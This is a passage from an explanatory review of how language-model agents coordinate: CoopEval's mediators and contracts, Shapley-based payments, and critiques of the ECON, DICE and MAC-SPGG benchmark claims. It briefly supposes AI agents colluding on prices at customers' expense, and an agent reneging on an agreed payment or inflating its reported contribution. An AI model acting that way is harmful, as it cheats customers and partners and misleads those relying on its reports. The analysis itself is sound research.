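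In the database game, a device can satisfy the obedience inequalities and still serve the agents badly. Suppose a device tells both agents to push a fifth of the time, which crashes the database, and otherwise picks one agent at random to push and tells the other to yield. All four inequalities hold, but each agent expects only 3.6, compared with 4.5 from a public coin, and the two would do better to agree to ignore the device.

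In a 2007 experiment with a game much like Chicken, Timothy Cason and Tridib Sharma studied why people disobey a device that recommends actions. Players would have earned more if both had followed the device than they could from any mixture of Nash equilibria, yet they were reluctant to follow some of its recommendations. They did follow those recommendations when playing against computer programs that always obeyed, even when another person received the program's earnings. This suggests that people disobeyed because they doubted the other player would obey, rather than because they disliked how the device divided the payoffs.

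That doubt can be reasonable. In the database game, the best private device tells one agent to push only when it has told the other to yield. If the other agent obeys with probability *q*, the expected payoff is 7*q* from pushing and 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from yielding, so the first agent should push only if *q* is above ⅔. At an obedience rate of 75%, pushing is only slightly better, with an expected payoff of 5.25 compared with 5 for yielding. Software agents could have an advantage because a platform might be able to show each agent that the other's program follows the device.

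### Advice to language models

Advice can help most in games with several equilibria, where agents need a way to choose a good one. In *Learning to Mediate Equilibrium Selection in LLM Games*, Liu, Riemer and colleagues trained a controller to help language models make this choice in repeated games. The controller decides when to intervene and influences the players with messages. It has no access to their internal workings, and its only training signal is the group's welfare.

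The experiments used two training methods. PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, gives an intervention credit for what happens in later rounds, while a *contextual bandit* counts only the current round. PPO did better in repeated social dilemmas, where the benefit of a message may come several rounds later. The bandit was good enough in a price-competition game whose rewards arrived every round.

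The PPO controller achieved higher welfare than either never or always intervening. It matched the middling hand-written rules but did worse than the best one in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It also learned not to intervene in games that the models already handled well. Removing the content of its messages lowered welfare, but doing the same to a controller that intervened every time made no difference. Well-timed messages may therefore carry information that constant ones do not.

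The main weakness is that a controller worked poorly when the players' prompts changed. It beat the best hand-written rule in its best-matched condition, but a platform that hosts other companies' agents can't choose their prompts and may not be able to see them. Someone also has to define welfare for the training signal, and a controller that learned to raise sellers' total profits would help them run a cartel.

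*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) studies a coordinator that offers agents payments along with its recommendations. The coordinator knows the rules of the game and its own objective, but not the agents' payoffs. It learns about those payoffs from the final outcome of each round, computes the correlated equilibrium that best serves its objective, and steers the agents to it. Over *T* rounds, the average payment shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/8), ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving this bound takes 256 times as many rounds.

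This is a mathematical result, not a test with language models, but it removes the demanding assumption that the designer knows what every agent wants. The agents still end up at a correlated equilibrium, and in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma defection is the dominant action whatever the coordinator recommends, so the coordinator can't keep them cooperating once the payments have faded. Tewolde and colleagues left Aumann's recommendations out of CoopEval, their comparison of ways to sustain cooperation, for the same reason.

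### The CoopEval experiment

CoopEval compares four changes to the game: repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts. None of them requires agents to care about each other. Training or instructing agents to be cooperative, by contrast, works only if every developer does it, and some training makes results worse. Madmoun and Lahlou found that taking agents through a series of progressively harder games lowered their payoffs by 27.4% in a repeated public goods game with punishment.

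Tewolde and colleagues used four social dilemmas.

- In the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A player that defects alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0.
- In the *Traveler's Dilemma*, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller gets that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2. Each seller wants to undercut the other slightly, so both end up at 2.
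- In the *public goods game*, each of three players can give up 1 to produce 0.5 for every player, including itself.
- In the *Trust Game*, the first player decides whether to invest more money with the second, and the second decides whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if the first invests and the second shares, and 4 if neither does. If only the first cooperates, it gets 0 and the second gets 20.

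The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each model saw the full payoff rules and an instruction to maximise its own points. The actions had neutral labels such as A0 and A1. The model gave a probability for each action, and the software used those probabilities to draw one. The researchers ran almost every combination of models and player positions three times. Including a Stag Hunt added as a check, this produced more than 50,000 decisions.

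Under repetition, the same players met again with 80% probability after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, players changed partners every round. One version showed players their partner's recent record, and a fuller version added the records of that partner's former partners, and so on.

The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each model proposed a mediator by stating which action the mediator would play for the agents that delegated to it, depending on how many delegated. The models then voted for as many proposals as they liked. The software chose at random among the proposals with the most votes, and each model decided whether to delegate to the winner or act for itself.

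A contract instead attached a payment to each action. For example, an agent that cooperated might receive 2 points from the others. The models proposed and voted on contracts in the same way, and the winning contract took effect only if all of them signed it.

### Why a mediator can sustain cooperation

By Theorem 1 of the CoopEval paper, if a joint action *a* gives every player strictly more than some Nash equilibrium of the game does, players can get the payoffs of *a* in a *subgame perfect equilibrium* under mediators or contracts. In such an equilibrium, the players' strategies are a Nash equilibrium from every point of the game onward, so no one relies on a threat they wouldn't carry out. The same holds under repetition and the fuller version of reputation if another round is likely enough.

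The proof for mediators uses a mediator, μ, that plays *a* for the agents if they all delegate. If any agent opts out, μ plays the parts of s\* that belong to the agents that delegated. Each agent proposes μ, votes only for μ, and delegates to it if it wins. If another mediator wins, each agent plays its own part of s\*.

No agent gains by departing from this plan, as we can see by working backward from the last decision. If μ has won and the others delegate, an agent that also delegates gets its payoff from *a*. If it opts out, it plays against the others' parts of s\* and gets at most its payoff from s\*, which is lower. If another mediator has won, the others play s\*, so playing its own part of s\* is a best response. Only a win for μ leads to the better outcome, so each agent has good reason to propose μ and vote only for μ.

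In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a mediator μ, each agent can cooperate, defect or delegate to μ. The mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone.

| | B: cooperate | B: defect | B: delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **A: defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A: delegate** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better when the other agent delegates too. This depends on how the mediator responds when an agent opts out. If the mediator cooperated even for an agent that delegated alone, the other agent could defect and get 3 instead of 2. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg make the same distinction between intermediaries that can punish agents for opting out and ones that can't. Only intermediaries that can punish can sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

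Contracts change the payoffs directly. Suppose both agents sign a contract under which an agent that cooperates receives 2 points from the other. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each gets 2. If only A cooperates, A gets 0 + 2 = 2 and B gets 3 − 2 = 1. If both defect, each gets 1. Whatever the other does, each agent gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperating is now the dominant action.

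### What the models did

Without any device, the recent models nearly always defected. Only GPT-4o cooperated often, about half the time in every game except the public goods game. To combine results across games, Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The table applies that scale to their average payoffs in each game.

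| Device | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveler's Dilemma | Public goods | Trust | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediators | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

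The four devices have similar theoretical guarantees, but their results differ widely. Contracts lead mediators by 0.11 on average, almost entirely because of the public goods game. In the other three games, the two devices are within 0.05 of each other. Repetition does better than both in the Trust Game.

Group size may explain the public goods result. If each agent delegates 80% of the time, two agents both delegate 64% of the time, but three all delegate only 51%. A mediator that punishes any opt-out would then defect in nearly half of the three-agent games. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, even when it was clearly in their interest. A contract also needs everyone's signature, but the models signed winning contracts more reliably than they delegated, and the choice that followed was easy.

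The models were fairly good at designing mediators and contracts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Trust Game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it a Nash equilibrium for everyone to delegate. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least weakly dominant. One good proposal was often enough, because the models usually voted for it.

The overall average payoff doesn't show who benefits from a contract. In the public goods game, everyone gets 1 if all defect and 1.5 if all contribute. Under contracts, Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 0.85, less than if everyone had defected. Claude's results varied widely between runs, so the exact figure means little, but the researchers also describe the model as sometimes too generous under contracts. Contracts move points between agents, so one agent can gain from another's poor judgement.

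The weak results for reputation are harder to explain. Fuller records lowered cooperation, even though they should make it easier to tell a defector from an agent that was only punishing one. The models also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. Tewolde suggests that agents find contracts and mediators easier to understand, but have trouble deciding how to act on a long history. He cautions that CoopEval tested only one or two versions of each mechanism, and that a reputation system with an agreed rule for judging past behaviour might do better.

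The ranking also depends on the kind of game. In the Stag Hunt, where cooperating is already an equilibrium, the average payoff out of a possible 5 was 3.67 without a device, 4.33 with contracts, and 4.96 with the simpler form of reputation. GPT-4o gained only a little from contracts, and Qwen3-30B gained nothing. An elaborate device can hinder agents that only need reassurance that the others will cooperate.

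### Selection and the equilibrium that remains

Users would probably abandon models that earned them little. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with *replicator dynamics*, a method from evolutionary biology in which strategies that do well become more common. All six models started with equal shares of the population. At each of 1,000 steps, the simulation multiplied each model's share by e raised to a tenth of its average payoff against the current population, and rescaled the shares to add up to 1.

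| Device | Equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediators | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a device, selection eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, whereas with one it eliminated the models that used the device badly. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B came second when all models had equal shares of the population, but second to last after selection, when it had fewer generous partners to profit from. The table omits reputation because players kept changing partners, so there were no fixed pairings for calculating payoffs.

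The simulation reused payoffs from matches the models had already played and changed only how common each model was, so no model learned anything during it. The near-perfect scores therefore mean that some of the six models cooperated almost fully with one another and earned more than the rest. They don't show how well a device would work against an agent built to exploit it.

Universal defection is still an equilibrium, because an agent gains nothing by delegating if nobody else does, or by signing a contract that the others will reject. The simulation avoided this outcome because it started with several models that were willing to use the devices. In a population of agents that never delegate, selection would have had no delegating agents to favour.

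With a good mediator, this equilibrium is at least fragile. In the three-action table, an agent that delegates gets 1 against a defector, the same as a defector gets, and 2 against another delegator. A small group of delegators would therefore do better than the defectors around them and would spread. This suggests that a platform should recruit a few delegators before it opens to others.

### Why strangers defect when copies often cooperate

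Without a device, the recent models in CoopEval defected almost every time, whereas most of the models that Sinishaw and colleagues tested put some probability on cooperating in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Both studies told the models to maximise their own reward, but Sinishaw and colleagues also told theirs that they faced copies of themselves. CoopEval's instructions mentioned only "another player", even when a model was playing against itself.

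The evidential argument for cooperating with a copy doesn't apply to a model that has no information about its partner. Such a model can base its choice only on the payoffs, which favour defection. The earlier experiments with similarity scores fit this explanation, but the two studies used different models and prompts, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the information the models had about their partners.

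The models' written reasoning fits this account. Without a device, almost none of it mentioned trust or the common good. When models cooperated under a device, they mostly cited their own payoff or what was stable in equilibrium. GPT-5.2, itself one of the players, classified the reasoning, and a model's written reasons may not be what caused its choice. Even so, a company that sees its own agents cooperate in internal tests shouldn't expect them to treat another company's agents the same way.

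### Payments based on contribution

The contracts in CoopEval reward actions that the agents name in advance. *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead has language models negotiate payments based on how much each contributed.

The simplest example is a two-agent game called Escape Room. Each agent goes to a door or a lever. If they choose differently, the one at the door gets 10 and the one at the lever loses 1. If they choose the same, both lose 1. An agent at the lever always loses 1, so it never has a selfish reason to be there.

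Together the agents can gain 10 − 1 = 9. Either agent could do either job, so the Shapley value gives each of them 4.5, and the agent at the door should pay the other 5.5. If both expect this payment, they have no conflict over the jobs, because each gets 4.5 whichever job it does. They only need to choose different jobs, which they can settle with a single message.

The workflow has three parts. A negotiation protocol gives agents fixed message formats for announcing an action, proposing a payment with a reason, and accepting, rejecting or countering an offer. During the task, each agent considers whether its planned action would help or harm the others, and asks for or offers payment accordingly. After the task, each agent estimates its contribution from the task record, and the agents negotiate the final division.

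Hua and colleagues tested Escape Room with one model, DeepSeek-V3. The agents consistently failed without negotiation and cooperated occasionally with ordinary negotiation. Adding the reasoning about help and harm got them to cooperate, but whichever agent first secured a deal could take too large a share. With the full workflow, the agents cooperated and received nearly equal payoffs.

A more complex game, Raid Battle, had four heroes fighting a boss for up to ten turns. A hero earned 2 points for attacking, but only 0.5 for healing a teammate or drawing the boss's attacks. If they won, the team also received

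100 · (1 − share of heroes dead) · (1 − turns used / 10).

With the full workflow, the heroes shared the dangerous job of drawing attacks and performed better than heroes that used ordinary negotiation. The final calculation also gave more credit for support. Without it, the hero that drew most of the attacks received 4.5% too little at the easiest level and 6.3% too little at the middle one, by the researchers' measure.

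The conflict in this game may be milder than it looks. If the team wins in six turns, one death lowers its reward from 40 to 30. If the heroes split the reward equally, a hero whose healing prevents that death saves itself 2.5 points and gives up only 1.5 by not attacking. A selfish hero that understood the rules would already have a reason to heal in that situation, so some of the improvement may come from better planning rather than from the payments.

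The third test used ChatDev, a simulated software company in which language models play roles such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer. The models built a body-mass calculator and a painting program. Hua and colleagues compared each role's share of the reward with a range based on the role's lines of code, decisions, documents and bug fixes.

| Role | Calculator: share | Calculator: range | Painting: share | Painting: range |
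|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 15% | 7.5–17.5% | 5% | 4.3–10.0% |
| Counselor | 3% | 2.1–6.4% | 5% | 1.3–3.8% |
| Product chief | 20% | 5.4–14.4% | 20% | 5.9–16.3% |
| Technology chief | 25% | 5.0–11.7% | 10% | 8.6–20.0% |
| Programmer | 25% | 30.9–47.1% | 35% | 26.4–39.1% |
| Reviewer | 12% | 11.1–17.9% | 25% | 15.6–25.9% |

Only seven of the twelve shares fall within their ranges, even though the ranges are wide. For the calculator, the technology chief received as much as the programmer, who wrote 45 of the 52 lines of code. Hua and colleagues consider the agreement strong and attribute the gaps to subjective judgements about management. But even a perfect match would be weak evidence about Shapley values, because counting lines and documents doesn't show what the team would have achieved without a given role. Hua and colleagues also describe the rewards in this test as assigned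 by humans, so it is unclear how much the workflow determined them.

As printed, the formula that the agents use after a task takes an agent's contribution to the full team in every term, instead of averaging the agent's contributions to different groups. The weights add up to 1, so the result is leave-one-out credit. In Escape Room, if an agent alone achieves nothing, this would give each agent 9, although they have only 9 to share. The equal division in the example therefore requires the ordinary Shapley formula or further bargaining.

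The workflow also has no step that forces an agent to pay. In Escape Room, the agent at the door could agree to pay 5.5, collect its 10 and then refuse. A partner that foresaw this would not pull the lever. The workflow has no independent check on contributions either. The software can add up the team's rewards, but each agent estimates what the team would have earned without it, and has a reason to exaggerate its contribution. A binding contract would enforce the payment, and a neutral evaluator would help make the estimates more reliable.

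### What each device needs

In the database game, the best symmetric advice gives each agent 5.25, while a mediator or a contract can give each of them 6. The mediator yields for both agents if both delegate and pushes for an agent that delegates alone. An agent that opts out while the other delegates can therefore get at most 2. The contract pays an agent 2 points for yielding. But the agents have to hand over either their choice of action or some of their payoff.

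| Device | What agents must trust | What someone must enforce | Common currency | Knowledge of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The sender's odds and the other agents' obedience | Nothing | Not needed | Enough to make obeying worthwhile |
| Mediator | That it will act as announced | The delegated choices | Not needed | An outcome that every agent prefers to the fallback |
| Contract | The record of who did what | The payments | Needed | How much each agent gains by defecting |
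| Shapley payments | The measure of contributions | The payments, after the task | Needed | What each group could achieve |

Mediators look especially promising for agents whose values conflict. The theorem compares each agent's payoff only with what it would otherwise get, so nobody has to weigh one agent's privacy against another's money. Contracts did better in CoopEval, but the software could move points freely between agents, enforce every payment and observe every action. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that such transfers are often impossible, for example when an item has sentimental value for only one side.

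A mediator still has to choose among the outcomes that everyone prefers to the fallback. This was easy in CoopEval, where each game had one obvious cooperative outcome. In the scheduling game from earlier, one company's agent would propose a mediator that always picks the morning, and the other's would propose one that always picks the evening. If each agent voted for its own proposal, the software would break the tie at random, so the voting rule rather than the mediator would provide a fair lottery. CoopEval's mediators also had to play the same action for every agent that delegated, so they couldn't give those agents different jobs.

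Stronger devices can also help agents cooperate at the expense of others. Suppose the payoffs in the earlier web-service table are profits, with "light use" standing for a high price and "heavy use" for a low one. Two sellers get 3 each if both charge the high price and 1 each if both charge the low one. A mediator that punishes a seller for opting out can keep both prices high at the customers' expense, even though charging the low price is each seller's dominant action.

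Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg work out when even the strongest intermediary can't do this. One sufficient condition is that the intended outcome has the highest total payoff and each player can guarantee itself its share of that total by playing its own part. In the pricing example, a regulator could meet this condition by fining a seller 2.5 for charging the high price. The sellers then get a total of 1 if both charge the high price, 1.5 if only one does, and 2 if both charge the low price. Any plan that sometimes uses a high price therefore leaves at least one seller with less than 1 on average, and that seller would opt out because it can always get at least 1 by charging the low price.

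Tewolde proposes that designers publish a "mechanism card" for each device, much as AI companies publish documentation for their models. The card would list what the device needs, what its designers have proved about it, which version they tested, and how it failed. For a contract, the card could state who records the agents' actions and whether a stronger agent can talk a weaker one into a bad deal.

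The Russian trading platform described earlier already has digital signatures and spending limits, which would help with contracts between agents, but its reported deals are ordinary purchases at an agreed price. Such purchases are easier to enforce than a contract that pays an agent to limit its use of a shared service, because someone would first have to measure how much the agent held back.

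## Benchmark tests of teams steered towards an equilibrium

Some developers use equilibrium as a training target for teams whose members have no conflicting goals, such as several language models working on the same maths problem or travel plan. The papers on three such systems, ECON, DICE and MAC-SPGG, report that they score higher on benchmarks than single models, but it is much less clear how much of the improvement comes from the equilibrium.

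### Equilibrium among agents with one goal

In a common-payoff game, every best joint action is a Nash equilibrium. If one agent could gain by deviating, everyone would gain, so the joint action would not have been the best.

But many poor joint actions are equilibria too. Suppose three models answer a maths question, the team submits the majority answer, and each model gets 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If all three give the same wrong answer, no model can change the majority alone, so the team is in equilibrium even though every model gets 0.

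*DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-agent example. Both agents get 1 if they both choose L, 0.7 if they both choose R, and nothing if they differ. Both matching choices are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each agent chooses L about 41% of the time and gets only 0.41 on average.

A designer who could work out the best joint action would assign it. But when agents learn separately, a good rule for selecting an equilibrium can stop them from mixing incompatible conventions, and stability keeps them from drifting away from a good convention. To show that equilibrium helps a team, an experiment has to separate these benefits from those of extra models, attempts and training.

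### How ECON works

ECON, short for Efficient Coordination via Nash Equilibrium, is an earlier system by largely the same researchers. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Debate to Equilibrium*, tested it mainly with one coordinator and three *execution models*, which answer in four steps:

1. The coordinator reads the question and writes a strategy of about 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). For a question about the cost of three pizzas with a tip, the strategy is to calculate the subtotal, work out 20% of it, and add the two.
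2. Each execution model receives the question and the strategy, but doesn't see the other models' answers.
3. A small *belief network* attached to each execution model turns that model's history into a list of numbers. These numbers set two controls on how the model writes, one of which is *temperature*, the amount of randomness in its choice of words.
4. The execution models answer separately, and the coordinator combines their answers into a final one.

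The model's "belief" about the others is the list of numbers, rather than a readable forecast such as a 70% chance that another model will answer $43.20. Each model also gets instructions to consider what the others might do and to align its answer with a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

Training adjusts only the small networks around the language models. These networks have about 1.7 million parameters in most of the tests. Each execution model earns reward for agreeing with the final answer, for solving the task, and for contributing to the team's solution.

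A *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium for players with private information. Let θᵢ be agent *i*'s private information, which in ECON is its own history, and let its strategy πᵢ specify an action for every possible history. The strategies are in equilibrium if, for every agent *i* and every alternative strategy πᵢ′,

E[Uᵢ(πᵢ(θᵢ), π₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ))] ≥ E[Uᵢ(πᵢ′(θᵢ), π₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ))],

where Uᵢ is agent *i*'s payoff and the average runs over the histories the agents might have. As in Aumann's argument, the agents share a common prior.

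An action in ECON is a setting of the two controls, so at equilibrium no model can raise its expected reward by changing, say, its temperature. A model could still have written a much better answer. The reward for agreement can even support a bad equilibrium. If the coordinator and two models settle on a wrong answer, the third model loses reward for disagreeing.

### What ECON's regret bound assumes

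Xie and colleagues measure regret as the total gap, over *T* rounds, between the agents' equilibrium payoffs and their actual payoffs. With *N* agents and a discount factor γ, their upper bound on regret grows in proportion to N√T/(1 − γ), so the average gap per round shrinks towards zero as *T* increases.

The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that each model's beliefs stay close to the coordinator's, and that those beliefs change in a stable way. It also assumes a convex set of policies, smooth gradients and a learning rate that falls over time. Under these conditions, the errors in round *t* shrink like 1/√t, and adding them up gives the bound. Neural networks may not meet these conditions, and the published settings list a single learning rate for each network rather than a falling one.

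Even if every assumption holds, the bound compares the team with an equilibrium that may not be the best one. In the earlier example, two agents that settle on R have no regret relative to that equilibrium, although they get 0.7 instead of 1.

Xie and colleagues also prove that regret in a debate between models grows in proportion to *T*, but the proof treats debate as a zero-sum game. The result would not apply if models debating a maths problem were all rewarded for the right answer.

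### What ECON's tests isolate

The table compares methods on two maths benchmarks, all using Llama 3.1 70B.

| Method | MATH: accuracy | MATH: tokens | GSM-Hard: accuracy | GSM-Hard: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, three rounds | 71.6% | 2,155 | 42.0% | 3,031 |
| One model, 64 attempts and a majority vote | 67.4% | 11,917 | 39.8% | 16,725 |
| ECON | 81.5% | 1,630 | 51.4% | 1,519 |

ECON beat a single model that made many more attempts, which is good evidence for the system as a whole. But the single model had neither a coordinator's strategy nor trained controls, so the comparison doesn't show which part of ECON helped.

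The abstract reports an average improvement of 11.2% over existing multi-model methods, but the results section gives that figure for the improvement over Tree of Thoughts, a search method that can run on one model. The improvement over rStar, which the paper classes as a multi-model method, is 6.4%.

Xie and colleagues attribute a 14% improvement to reaching Bayesian Nash equilibrium. The table they cite varies the rewards and the coordinator's strategy, which is a short hint, but doesn't compare teams in and out of equilibrium. Accuracy on MATH falls from 81.5% to 71.4% without a strategy, and to 62.7% with random rewards. The hint and a useful training signal therefore matter, but neither requires an equilibrium.

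In another test, removing the encoder that pools the models' beliefs lowers scores by 3.4 to 8.8 points, which shows that shared information helps during training. The smaller effects are hard to judge because ECON's score on GSM8K, an easier maths benchmark, is 92.7% in one table and 96.7% in others for the same base model.

The researchers also suggest that teams of different models do worse because they have more trouble reaching equilibrium. But a mixed team of small models scored 74.2% on MATH, while three copies of Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.7%.

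### How DICE selects a convention

ECON has no rule for choosing among several equilibria, a weakness that its designers acknowledge and that DICE takes as its starting point. Two models could work well together by dividing a problem into parts or by debating complete answers, but they may not if one tries to divide the problem while the other expects a debate.

The coordinator again posts a short message, three models answer separately, and the coordinator combines the answers. All the models can see the messages and combined results, but not one another's private work. In one version, DICE-PC, training changes only how each language model chooses settings such as temperature and access to tools. In the other, DICE-FT, training also adjusts the language models themselves.

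DICE adds an entropy bonus to each agent's payoff, so an agent maximises

expected payoff + α · entropy,

where a larger α favours more random choices. The result is the logit rule from quantal response equilibrium, with β = 1/α. DICE lets α vary between agents and situations.

In the two-agent example, suppose each agent chooses L with probability *x*. L is then worth *x* and R is worth 0.7(1 − *x*), so an equilibrium must satisfy

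x = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1.7x − 0.7)/α)).

Solving this equation for three values of α gives:

| α | Probability of L | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.9%, 38% or 0.1% | 1.00, 0.41 or 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 96% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 56% | 0.45 |

Once α passes about 0.26, only one equilibrium remains, and it favours the better convention. However, the agents' payoff is lower because they sometimes choose differently by chance.

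In larger teams, the remaining equilibrium can be one in which agents follow the worse convention. Suppose four agents can each use a new method or an old one. The team gets 6 if all four use the new method, and otherwise gets 1 for each agent that uses the old one. Everyone using the old method is therefore an equilibrium worth 4.

If each of the other three agents is equally likely to use either method, all three use the new one only an eighth of the time, and an agent does better with the old one. At α = 2, in the only equilibrium, each agent uses the new method about 44% of the time. The team then averages about 2.5, less than under either convention.

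### When DICE guarantees one equilibrium

DICE's theorem guarantees a single equilibrium if the smallest α exceeds a *coupling constant*, which measures how strongly the agents' choices affect one another's incentives. Xie and colleagues describe a game with zero coupling as fully cooperative, which can't be right in general because their two-agent game is fully cooperative and still has three equilibria when α is small.

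The coupling constant was estimated only for agents playing a text version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Estimating it for the large reasoning and planning benchmarks would have taken too much computation. On those benchmarks, the default values of α are 0.01 and 0.1, and rewards are at most 1. The two-agent game has payoffs on the same scale and keeps all three equilibria at those values of α. The benchmark teams may differ from that game, but we don't know that they had only one equilibrium.

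The Hanabi experiment is the most direct test of the entropy term. Two copies of Qwen3-4B played with their weights fixed while a small decision layer learned with or without the term. After 80 rounds of training, the estimated gap from optimal play was more than 20 times smaller with the term. However, entropy bonuses also encourage a single learner to explore, so some of the improvement could come from better exploration rather than from selecting one equilibrium.

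### Where the 4.3 and 8.5 points come from

Xie and colleagues report average gains of 4.3 percentage points for DICE-PC and 8.5 for DICE-FT on six reasoning and planning benchmarks. Both use three 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. We can reproduce the first figure from the published scores by comparing DICE-PC with the best method using models of that size on each benchmark, and the second by comparing DICE-FT with a fine-tuned debate team that has a judge.

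That debate team is a weak baseline, because it averages 71.3% while a single 4-billion-parameter model with a few worked examples in its prompt averages 76.4%. DICE-FT averages 79.8%, only 3.4 points more than the single model. DICE-PC scores even higher, although it never changes the language models.

A separate comparison helps explain DICE-PC's improvement. It gives these average scores:

| System | One run | Choosing among several runs |
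|---|---|---|
| One model | 76.4% | 77.9% |
| Three models with fixed settings | 78.5% | 79.4% |
| DICE-PC | 79.8% | 81.2% |

Learned coordination adds 1.3 points in a single run and 1.8 when the system can choose among eight runs. These are the relevant figures for judging the coordination method, and they are much smaller than the headline gains. They still don't isolate the effect of the entropy term, because the team with fixed settings had no comparable training.

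The table also suggests that DICE-PC beats a single model by 3.3 points when both use the same number of tokens. But on AIME24, a set of competition maths problems, DICE-PC reportedly uses about 4,200 tokens for eight runs by three models, or only 175 per answer, while a single model uses about 1,100. Three answers of that length plus a coordinator's messages would total roughly 4,200 tokens, so the figure may cover only one of the eight runs. If so, the single model may have had far fewer attempts than the team.

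Training for the reasoning benchmarks took about 6 GPU-hours for DICE-PC and 18 for DICE-FT, and training for planning took 8 and 22. This is little compute by the standards of language-model training, but a developer would have to repeat some of the training for new tasks.

On TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips within a budget and other constraints, DICE with GPT-4 produced valid plans in 9.3% of test cases when it had to gather the information and plan, and in 15.2% when it only had to plan. ECON had reported the same rates, so these results give no evidence that DICE's changes helped.

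### MAC-SPGG and the reward for effort

In *MAC-SPGG* (Multi-Agent Cooperation Sequential Public Goods Game), models work one after another without a coordinator. In *Everyone Contributes!*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) let each model see either only the previous model's contribution or all earlier ones. The last model's answer is the team's answer.

To stop models from leaving the work to one another, the designers give model *i* the reward

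Rᵢ = −ℓᵢ + (ρ/n)·C − P·1(C < B) + γ·(cᵢ/B)·C.

Here ℓᵢ measures the resources the model uses, such as tokens. The score of the final answer is *C*, and ρ/n is each model's share of that score. The third term subtracts a penalty P if the final score falls below a threshold *B*. The last term is a bonus that grows with both the model's own score cᵢ and the final score.

By the theorem, if ρ, γ and P are large enough, the game has a single subgame perfect equilibrium, in which every model contributes and the team reaches the threshold. One condition is that ρ/n exceeds the highest cost of raising quality by one unit. This removes the usual incentive to free-ride when raising a model's quality by one unit also raises the final score by one unit. The result that every model contributes also follows partly from the proof's assumption that a language model always produces something with a positive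 score.

Liang and colleagues tested a chain of three small models that ended with Qwen3-8B. The chain scored 95% on GSM8K when each model saw only its predecessor. Qwen3-8B alone scored 92% when its prompt included worked examples. The order of the models made a larger difference, with scores of 61% to 72% when the smallest model came last and 90% to 96% in the other orders.

The researchers also tested chains of three Qwen3-8B models with and without the mechanism.

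| System | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| One Qwen3-8B with worked examples | 67% | 92% |
| Three without the mechanism | 68–71% | 74–77% |
| Three with the mechanism | 78–80% | 94–95% |

On GSM8K, the chain without the mechanism scores far below one of its members working alone. Most of the mechanism's apparent gain comes from making up this loss, and the improvement over a single model is only 2 or 3 points. The MMLU gain is more impressive, but Liang and colleagues don't report how a single Qwen3-8B would do with three attempts. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the public-goods reward from the effect of training in general.

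The same study tested ECON, built from small models, as a baseline. It scored 89% on GSM8K and 64% on MMLU, lower than the single Qwen3-8B model on both. ECON's large advantage in its original paper's tests may therefore depend on the models and prompts.

### A fairer test, and agents with opposed goals

A fairer experiment for all three systems would train a second team with the same models, messages, attempts and computing time, but with one central learner choosing every model's settings to maximise the team's score. If that team did just as well, the equilibrium target would add nothing to accuracy, though it could still be useful where agents have to learn separately. Retraining both teams many times and pairing agents from different runs would show whether the equilibrium method reliably selects the same convention.

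These benchmarks provide little evidence about agents with opposed goals. The maths problems have answers that everyone can accept as correct, and the designer sets every model's reward. MAC-SPGG comes closest to a conflict, because each model loses reward for making an effort, but the designer raises the rewards until effort gains a model more than it loses. If the agents belonged to two companies, the companies would have to find the money for such bonuses.

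ECON rewards agents for agreeing with the final answer. In a price negotiation, a coordinator that similarly rewarded two trading agents for agreeing with its proposed price could train the seller's agent to accept a bad deal.

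## Benchmark tests of teams trained with Shapley credit

A team that trains towards an equilibrium still has to work out which members need to improve, and Shapley credit is one proposed way to do that. However, the main system with Shapley in its name uses a simpler calculation, and the tests so far don't show that the Shapley formula itself makes a team better.

### Why a shared reward teaches slowly

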